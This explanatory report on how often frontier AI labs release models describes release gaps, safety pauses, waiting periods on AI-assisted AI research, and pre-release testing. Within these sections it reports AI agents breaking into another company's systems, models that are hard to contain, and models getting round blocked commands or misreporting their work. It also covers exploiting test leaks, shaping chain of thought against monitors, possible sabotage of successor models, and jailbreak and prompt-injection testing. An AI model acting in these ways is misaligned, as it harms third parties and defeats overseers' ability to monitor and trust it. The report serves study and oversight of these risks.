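Further post-training is quicker because the laboratory skips pretraining, the largest calculation. If, for illustration, the extra training takes a tenth of the operations, the same chips at the same utilisation need about two weeks. Reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently, however, because the software has to wait for the model to finish long attempts and for a grader to score them. The laboratory also needs time to find the old version's weaknesses and prepare tasks that target them. Even so, a point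 release could plausibly follow the previous model within a few weeks. A large model pretrained from scratch could not plausibly follow that soon unless the laboratory started its training run long before launching the first model.

### Chips for users

A finished model also needs chips to answer requests, and chips used for this can't train another model at the same time. Suppose a model needs 10^12 operations to produce one token, and the chips run at 10% of their peak of 10^15 operations per second. Utilisation is usually lower when a model writes text than when it trains. Each chip then produces 100 tokens per second. If ten million users each want 1,000 tokens within the same hour, the laboratory needs about 28,000 chips, more than a quarter of the training cluster in the example above. A laboratory without spare chips can wait, take some from research, or let users in gradually.

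OpenAI gave users access to GPT-6 Astra gradually. According to TMTPost's *模型发布当天就过时* (2026), OpenAI wrote in its launch notes that it was running an entirely new system as a whole in production for the first time, and that it was gathering large amounts of computing power and expanding its capacity to serve the model. The Rundown AI called it a letdown that the biggest release of the year wasn't immediately available to everyone, though Altman said that the wait "should be quick". The evidence for a compute limit comes from OpenAI itself, but capacity may not have been the only reason for the staged launch, since the company also restricted the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities and had paused some development in August over safety concerns.

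A staged launch also makes it easier to compete on dates. OpenAI could announce Astra in the same week as its rivals' launches and give most customers access later. It may have chosen September 3 for that reason, but this is a guess, and nothing OpenAI said about the launch supports it.

Labs need chips that work well together. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites. It rented the facility to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, drawing on Bloomberg). The deal gave a competitor the use of a data centre that xAI could otherwise have used for its Grok models.

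The arrangement also means that one failure can affect several laboratories. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reported that an outage in early September hit both Grok and companies that rent SpaceX's computing power. The reports on the two episodes don't mention a postponed model, and Grok 4.7 came out on September 21, less than three weeks after the outage, so neither episode is evidence of a delayed Grok release.

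News reports directly link the delay of DeepSeek's R2 model to chips. After the success of R1 in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged the company to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend processors. DeepSeek tried to train R2, R1's successor, on the Ascend chips but couldn't complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) also attributes the delay to the failed training. DeepSeek later released V3.1 and V3.2 that year, but no model called R2.

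DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, was also late. An account linked to Chinese state television, quoted in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account*, attributed the delay to adapting V4 to Huawei's chips. State media have an interest in making a delay look like a strategy, so this explanation would be weak on its own. But before the launch, The Information had reported that V4 would run on Huawei's latest chips, and that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of them to offer the model to their own customers. The orders helped push up the chip's price by 20%. Making V4 work on Huawei hardware was evidently a real part of the preparation, although this doesn't show how many weeks it added.

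### AI that helps build AI

Laboratories increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. Anthropic's engineers write training and testing software with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and OpenAI's use Codex in the same way, according to SwiftAlerts. This helps each company produce a successor faster, and the successor is then a better tool for building the model after it. The released model doesn't improve itself from day to day, because its weights stay fixed.

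AI's role in the labs' own research is growing quickly. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of its AI research and development work in February 2026, 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August. At OpenAI, by mid-August, AI agents were working 3.1 times as many eight-hour days as human researchers. 新智元, which reports both sets of figures, uses them to explain why new models now appear so often. It also calculates that Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second.

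The drop from 46 to 26 days depends on which models 新智元 counts as flagships. By the rule used in the table above, Anthropic's mean interval between releases was 29 days from February 5 to June 30 and 26 days from June 30 to November 9. Claude's share of the work grew more than twentyfold between February and August, but the interval hardly changed. Anthropic may have spent the time it saved on larger improvements, and models it began building in the summer may not be out yet. So AI assistance could still be speeding up the work, but the release dates don't show it.

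AI tools may bring release dates forward only modestly. Suppose a model takes 60 days of research and coding, 80 days of training and 40 days of testing. If AI tools double the speed of research and coding, the total falls by one sixth, from 180 days to 150. Even if research and coding took no time, the model would still take 120 days. To save more, AI would have to shorten training or testing too, for example by writing software that raises chip utilisation. The companies' own figures are direct evidence that AI does a growing share of the work, but it is still an inference that launches come earlier as a result.

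### Investors and tired customers

Private investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI at nearly $1 trillion each in early September, when both were preparing to go public. According to IT之家, Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC that laboratories are competing for a share of customers' budgets and want to show developers that they innovate at least as fast as anyone else. TMTPost's *从“交卷”到“交差”* (2026) reports that Anthropic had listed on the Nasdaq by late November and was worth more than $1.27 trillion after its first day of trading. It argues that releasing models has become a performance target in itself.

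Investors care about release dates. TechNews' *Gemini 3.5 Pro 傳延後數月發布，Alphabet 股價挫 4.4%* (2026) reported that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4.4% on the news that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late. That is an incentive to launch on time, though Google still held the model back.

A stock offering could lead Anthropic or OpenAI to either speed up or delay releases. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) mentions a cynical theory that the laboratories slowed frontier launches in August to control their spending before going public. Commentators have also used stock offerings to explain a frantic September. Because the same motive has been used to explain both, it explains very little without evidence of what the companies decided, and its influence on any particular date is speculation for now.

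Customers' complaints ought to slow releases down. Companies that don't want to fall behind have to spend time and money comparing the prices and abilities of each new model. Zhen Lu, the chief executive of the AI company Runpod, told CNBC that "model fatigue" had become a real problem, according to IT之家. Lu was excited about the innovation but blamed an overheated market in which companies constantly have to seek attention.

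Fatigue could make customers slower to switch, which would reduce the reward for launching first. But there is little sign that fatigue has slowed the laboratories. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna 19 days after GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.1 Sol a week after that.

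## The gap between finishing a model and releasing it

The release gap is the time between when a laboratory finishes a model and when people outside the company can use it. This gap can be long even if a laboratory releases models often. If it finishes one model a month and releases each one five months later, it releases a new model every month, but its customers are always using one that is at least five months old while the laboratory has newer ones.

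The gap affects cadence only while it is changing. If F is the day a laboratory finishes a model and G is that model's release gap, then for two successive models:

interval between releases = (F₂ − F₁) + (G₂ − G₁)

A laboratory that finishes a model every 30 days and holds each one 5 days longer than the last releases a model every 35 days. To outsiders, this looks the same as slower development.

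The gap is hard to measure mainly because it is unclear when a model counts as finished. Pretraining may end months before post-training, and a laboratory may keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch. Laboratories rarely publish these dates, so most documented gaps are only rough limits.

| Model | Earliest documented point | Release | Time between | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished, August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | About 7 months | Company statement |
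| o3 | OpenAI announced it, December 20, 2024 | April 16, 2025 | 117 days | Public dates |
| GPT-5.2 | Business customers were testing it | December 11, 2025 | Several weeks | Company statement |
| Claude Fable 5 | Newest training data, January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 4 to 5 months | Company documentation |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI disclosed its first cybersecurity findings, August 7, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 27 days | Company statement |

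Only the GPT-4 row measures the gap directly. The Fable 5 figure is an upper limit, because Anthropic must have finished the model some time after adding the newest data. Astra was still in development on August 7, so its 27 days cover final work and testing, and the true gap may be shorter. The table therefore can't show whether gaps have grown or shrunk since 2023.

A gap of the same length also matters more when progress is faster. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a three-month gap amounts to about 3.5 points. If progress were twice as fast, it would amount to 7. Patel (2026) makes this argument in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* and also expects the gap itself to grow longer.

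### Mythos Preview

Scientific American reported that in spring 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to chosen partners because, the company said, the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic kept developing the model's successors during the hold. It never released Mythos Preview to the public, and in June it released the more restricted Fable 5 instead.

The evidence for holding the model back was Anthropic's own assessment. Anthropic decided both how dangerous the model was and when a version of it was safe enough to sell, though its assessment may still be correct.

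### OpenAI's slowdown over Astra

OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 was a series of separate pauses, and they didn't all affect the model it released in September.

The first followed the July incident in which OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the other workloads one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of the training for Astra.

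On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cybersecurity capabilities in Astra. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its safety framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview for a similar reason four months earlier, so the claim holds only if "slowing" means slowing development as well as release.

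OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause on August 18, apparently after it ended. At that point, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but kept holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The large run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back probably did little to delay the September release, though it may have delayed a later one. OpenAI says the two-week pause and the extra security work delayed parts of the September model's development and release.

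The slowdown also had a lasting effect on computing needs. OpenAI now monitors its stronger models during training and testing with tools, and since August 7 it has monitored all use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 83% (1/1.2) for the original work, so a job that once took 30 days would take 36.

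By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. These results are much stronger evidence of danger than the August statement, in which OpenAI said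 only that it couldn't rule out danger.

The evidence that Astra was safe to release is harder to judge. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI relied on other safeguards, such as classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts, to catch some of these.

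On September 1, OpenAI still wouldn't give a date for the broad release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it began the staged launch of the model as GPT-6 Astra. It planned to open the advanced cybersecurity functions to more defenders later, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For ordinary users, a monitor could stop the model in the middle of a task. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, they might have to review the action before the task could continue, while a task sent through the API would stop.

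The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted in August that the pause would survive commercial pressure. OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after the first warning, in the same week as three rivals' launches. By then it had added real safeguards, but it had decided for itself when they were good enough. The dates are consistent with OpenAI either finishing its work carefully or lowering its standard to launch sooner.

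### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic at first saw no need for a pause like OpenAI's, saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But less than a month later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

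On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and its models' alignment, meaning how reliably they act as their developers and users intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

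Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others. Nolan also mentions rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to break encryption. In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in cryptography but said these posed no immediate threat to the public. Nothing published so far links those findings to the delay.

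Anthropic's decision to start training a model six weeks late moves both the finish date and the release date by about six weeks, so the gap between them stays the same. News headlines described the decision as a pause in releasing a model, but Anthropic hasn't begun to train that model. The Straits Times reports two other steps that affect the gap more directly. Anthropic pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and it recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The release pause probably began after November 9, when Anthropic launched Fable 5.2.

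Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which models how AI might speed up its own development, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, but thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

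The two estimates measure different things. A six-week delay can matter commercially because rivals may release a better model in the meantime. It matters much less for when dangerous capabilities arrive if Anthropic's researchers keep working and apply what they learn to a training run in January.

### Models kept inside the company

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

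OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither reply shows how far ahead the internal models are. The claim that they are much stronger is based on Axios' reporting and can't be converted into a lead in months.

Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI and technology, argues that a laboratory should have to give the public access to a model for at least 90 days before using it to build the next one. Under this proposal, laboratories could still take time to add safeguards, and the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research so that foreign rivals couldn't use it for that purpose.

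A model that helps build its successor could poison the successor's training data or leave hidden weaknesses in the software meant to contain it. Patel argues that if a company's monitors can't reliably catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they can't be trusted to catch this sabotage either. On this view, before a laboratory lets a model build another, it must solve at least the problems it would have to solve before a public release.

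This argument is persuasive about monitoring and misaligned behaviour, but the subset claim goes too far. Millions of strangers can use a public model, and some will spend weeks trying to get around its safeguards. An internal model has far fewer users, and the company knows who they are. A well-behaved model could therefore be safe enough for internal research but too dangerous to release to the public.

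Patel's argument about incentives is stronger. Releasing a model takes work that contributes little to building the next one, such as designing classifiers and interfaces, setting up secure hosting with cloud partners, resolving legal questions, and training the model to make presentations. As AI becomes more useful for AI research, the time a leading laboratory spends on that work becomes more valuable. Meanwhile, revenue from current models becomes less important compared with the gains from being first to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). A laboratory might also fear that each new release will provoke a reaction from the government or from workers whose jobs it threatens. So the leader may stop offering anything close to its best model unless a rule requires it.

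Such a rule could give a laboratory in a hurry a reason to release sooner, because the 90 days would start only at release and every day of further testing would also postpone the model's use in research. The laboratory could also release a heavily restricted version and use the unrestricted one internally. Patel accepts the internal use of Mythos if Fable is public, but Fable 5 sent cybersecurity requests to an older model, so public use of it would have revealed little about how Mythos behaves when hacking.

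### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposal is less strict, since it doesn't require a public release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes it among five principles for AI legislation, as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. A company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The concern behind the proposal has some outside support. METR, whose evaluators have been assessing Anthropic's safety practices, found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times.

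Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities, according to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Anthropic could therefore still use the model for safety work, or sell it, during the wait.

Making researchers wait for a new model slows their work only to the extent that it is better than the one they already use. The median gap between Anthropic's recent top public models is about 70 days. At that pace, a 60-day wait would leave its researchers without the newest model about 86% of the time, and a 14-day wait about 20% of the time, but for most of that time they would be only one version behind.

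The delay can still add up to more than the wait itself, because slower research also makes the next model arrive later. Suppose research speed is proportional to the ability of the model in use, and that ability would double every 120 days without a wait. With a wait of w days, ability grows at a steady rate g that satisfies

g = r × e^(−gw)

where r is the growth rate without a wait (ln 2/120 per day). For a wait of 60 days, the doubling time rises from 120 days to about 157. Over three doublings the total delay is about 110 days. A wait of 14 days raises the doubling time to about 129 days and costs about 28 days over three doublings. This simple version leaves out human researchers and limits on computing power, both of which would change the numbers.

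A detailed simulation gives results of similar size. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI research could speed itself up. It finds that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The delays are this short mainly because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

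In the same project, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The estimated delays for a 14-day wait are about two and four weeks, respectively.

The two analyses share a model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's calculation assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by dividing one large improvement into several small ones. Lifland's medians also come from wide ranges of possible outcomes, so a figure such as 126 days is a rough estimate.

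Even so, the estimates suggest that the opening waiting period in Amodei's plan would produce much less delay than he hopes for. In the September essay, he argued that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that each day of waiting produces 2.6 days of delay for a 14-day wait and 2.1 for a 60-day wait. At 2.1, the opening figure of 60 to 90 days would produce only about four to six months of delay, and a company would have to wait about 174 days to produce a year. It would probably have to wait longer, because the delay per day of waiting seems to fall as the wait grows. Amodei does want an agency to be able to extend the period substantially, and the waiting period is only one of the five principles.

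The same estimates help to explain why Anthropic chose 14 days. A company that waited 60 to 90 days on its own might reach automated research about two months later, which could erase most of its lead over American rivals who are only a few months behind. A 14-day wait risks much less of that lead but also achieves much less, though Lifland considers it "non-negligible" and useful as practice for a longer one.

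### Limits on training

A waiting period restricts what a company does with a model after training it. A limit on pretraining loss would restrict training itself. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.10 has a loss of 2.30. Raising the probability to 0.11 lowers the loss to 2.21. Under a loss-based limit, no company could train a model below an agreed minimum loss, which would fall on a schedule.

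Loss is an attractive measure because companies can track it throughout pretraining, long before they can test a finished model for dangerous abilities. Loss also reflects better algorithms and data, which a limit on computing power would miss. But companies cut text into tokens differently, so they would need a common unit, such as loss per character. They would also need a shared test text that stays out of everyone's training data.

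A bigger weakness is that pretraining loss doesn't account for post-training. OpenAI's o1 models sharply raised the top score on Epoch AI's index in 2024, largely through reinforcement learning. The training run that OpenAI held back in August 2026 was also reinforcement learning, so a limit on pretraining loss wouldn't have applied to it.

Amodei prefers to tie limits to capabilities. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the November essay calls for blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research and development. A cap avoids having to judge whether a particular model is safe enough, which Lifland thinks nobody can yet do without contested judgement calls. But it would slow useful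 as well as dangerous research.

### Too little, or too convenient

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, whatever its competitors do. Using assumptions favourable to Anthropic, he calculates that waiting 14 days with each model would delay humans' loss of control by 84 days. He assumes six more generations of models before that point and no progress during the waits. The simulation gives a delay of only 37 days because research would continue during the waits.

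Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. Lifland thinks a slowdown in one country can't be enough, because making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier so that rivals will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz believes those practices are so inadequate that getting everyone to copy them doesn't make up for speeding up the race.

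Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the technology will bring great benefits. This argues against the United States stopping alone, but it is a weaker argument against Lifland's plan, which aims for an agreement with China and under which development would resume if China refused.

Other critics doubt Anthropic's motives. In September, Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Amodei was very concerned about the pace of AI but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock offering. Karpf also argued that outside monitors can't restrain a company as banking regulators do, because they lack the backing of government penalties. Scientific American had reported similar suspicions earlier in the year, when Anthropic raised the idea of a pause just days after confidentially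 filing to go public. To sceptics, the dramatic warnings looked like a way to attract regulation of frontier AI while Anthropic kept racing to develop it.

Anthropic went public on November 19 and announced the postponement eleven days later. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan, which suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to cost much, or that they liked something else in the announcement. The rise is weak evidence about Amodei's reasons. Moving more than 100 people away from building models is expensive, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen something cheaper. But the 14-day wait is the least expensive part of the plan for Anthropic, and Amodei has left the longer wait to a law that would also bind its competitors.

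## How a laboratory tests a model before release

A laboratory decides whether to release a model based mostly on tests it runs itself. It runs several kinds at once, starting during training and continuing until launch. Most of the examples below come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, one of the fullest public accounts of the process from late 2026.

### Checks during training

Testers run early checks on checkpoints so that developers can learn whether a model is becoming dangerous while they can still change the training or tighten security. Anthropic lists repeated evaluations of this kind in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

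OpenAI based its August warning about Astra on expert assessments and on internal test results from the previous few days, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Bad behaviour can also stop a model at this stage. Before OpenAI's staff can use an Astra model widely as a coding agent, the model has to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI added these controls after the Hugging Face incident and the August finding. It doesn't give the pass marks in the card, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the tests are.

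### Tests for dangerous capabilities

In an automated benchmark run, software gives the model a fixed set of tasks and a grader marks the results. Laboratories can repeat such runs on each new checkpoint at little expense. To test whether a model is dangerous, they choose tasks that stand in for a difficult step in causing serious harm.

OpenAI sets thresholds in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create a known severe threat. OpenAI thinks practical laboratory skill is a main obstacle for novices, so its four tests for this level measure how well a model finds mistakes in laboratory work. It compares each score with an "indicative threshold", usually based on how experts did. On 322 virology questions, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score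 of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.8%.

Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. But the company suspects that two of these tests are saturated, meaning strong models now score so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguish between them.

A low score can also mean that the model refused to answer. Handling refusals is therefore part of elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. On 60 questions about the unwritten knowledge involved in making biological weapons, Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.3%, well below the 80% threshold. OpenAI then counted all 16 refusals and evasive answers as successes, which raised the score to 54, or 90%. Leaving out those 16 questions would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra exceeds the threshold by either method, and without an adjustment its safety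 training would have made it look less dangerous than it was.

A more direct method is to test a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. OpenAI used one in its tests of Critical biological capability, which concern whether a model can help experts design something new.

| Test (what the model predicts) | Astra | Helpful-only version | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
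| Whether altered virus shells will assemble | 0.528 | Not separately reported | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a bacterial virus will evolve (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

None of the scores reached its threshold. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and worse on one, so refusals probably didn't lower the scores much. The thresholds are less certain, since OpenAI based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, says they are difficult to set and expects to change them.

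Tests can also leak information about their answers. In an older protein test, the model had to find which of five candidates would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some checkpoints inferred that only one was correct from the phrase "single_true" in a setting in the test software. OpenAI found this by reading transcripts and retired the test partly for this reason.

For AI self-improvement, OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78%, or 32 of them, which was still below the threshold for High. In another test, the model has to speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip. Its score is the fraction of the original training time it saves:

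score = (t₀ − t) / t₀

Here t₀ is the original time and t is the new one. Cutting a 60-minute run to 20 minutes scores 67%. The best human solution scores 72%. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI points out that tuning a small run doesn't show that a model could design and operate a frontier run.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than the company would like (Anthropic, 2026).

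Poor elicitation can make any of these results too low. If attempts are independent, a model that solves a task in 20% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). A tester who allows only one attempt could therefore badly underestimate what an attacker could achieve with repeated attempts. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason before answering. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompts, longer runs or a different scaffold might reveal more capability.

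### Attacks on the safeguards

Once a laboratory knows that a model could be dangerous, it has to find out whether users can reach the dangerous abilities. Testers try jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. The simplest measure is the share of attacks the model refuses. On a fixed set of jailbreaks for high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. The gap exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI had used attacks built to defeat earlier models. But half of the attacks came from a program that had played no part in generating Astra's training data, so Astra hadn't memorised those.

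An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measured attacks hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the Astra figure would imply about 0.6% per attempt, and an attacker would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real scenarios differ in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a persistent attacker can have a good chance of success even when the model's refusal rate is near 100%.

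OpenAI also attacked the complete system, including the classifiers that screen conversations. It replayed old jailbreaks, varied them, and ran automated searches for new ones. One part of this work used about 200,000 hours of A100 chip time, equivalent to running 1,000 chips for just over eight days. The attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard rules, which outsiders wouldn't be able to see.

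The most serious finding at this stage is a universal jailbreak, which works on many forbidden requests without changes. OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits (working attacks on software flaws), and added defences against them. It rates a jailbreak by how much forbidden help it unlocks and whether the model remains competent when it is used. A jailbreak that makes the model agree to everything but write broken code is less dangerous than one that leaves its skill intact. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met these criteria.

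### Honesty and obedience

Behavioural tests measure what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. In one, an automatic reviewer blocks a command from the model, and testers see whether the model tries to get around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another, the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the working environment, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so they couldn't have been in Astra's training data.

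Other tests check whether the model reports its work honestly. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what it had done in coding tasks four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was broken, Sol failed to report the fault ten times as often as Astra.

OpenAI gives no pass mark for any of these tests and mainly compares Astra with its predecessor. The comparison shows improvement but not how much misbehaviour is acceptable. Ignoring the point of a warning in 19% of runs could look like a failure by another standard. However, OpenAI notes that most of the situations were low-stakes and that it ran the test without its usual safeguards.

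Astra did clearly worse than earlier models in one area. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and a model that can shape this text at will is harder to monitor. When told to write its reasoning in a particular way, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of them and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. OpenAI writes that it won't accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it doesn't state the limit. It released Astra anyway, mainly because the model respected restrictions more reliably than its predecessor, so a bad result in this area doesn't automatically block a launch.

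### Replaying old conversations

Most tests use situations that testers invented or chose for their difficulty, so the results can't show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI developed to estimate that frequency.

The method starts with a random sample of real conversations between users and an older model. OpenAI strips out identifying information, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks each reply for particular kinds of misbehaviour. The forecast for each kind is

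forecast rate = bad replies / conversations replayed

After launch, OpenAI applies the same check to real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates. It also searches the replayed conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to track.

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 series models from August 2025 to March 2026. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts, covers only some of these categories. On those, the new method was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%.

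The method was less impressive at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared it with a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The new method came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better, so the results didn't support the team's advance prediction that it would be more accurate. It did better in the categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, coming closer in 8 of 11. Laboratories most need forecasts for these categories, but they can't know in advance which ones they will be.

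The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The large errors persisted, so they came mostly from differences between the replay software and the real product. If the software had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it suspects was the main mismatch.

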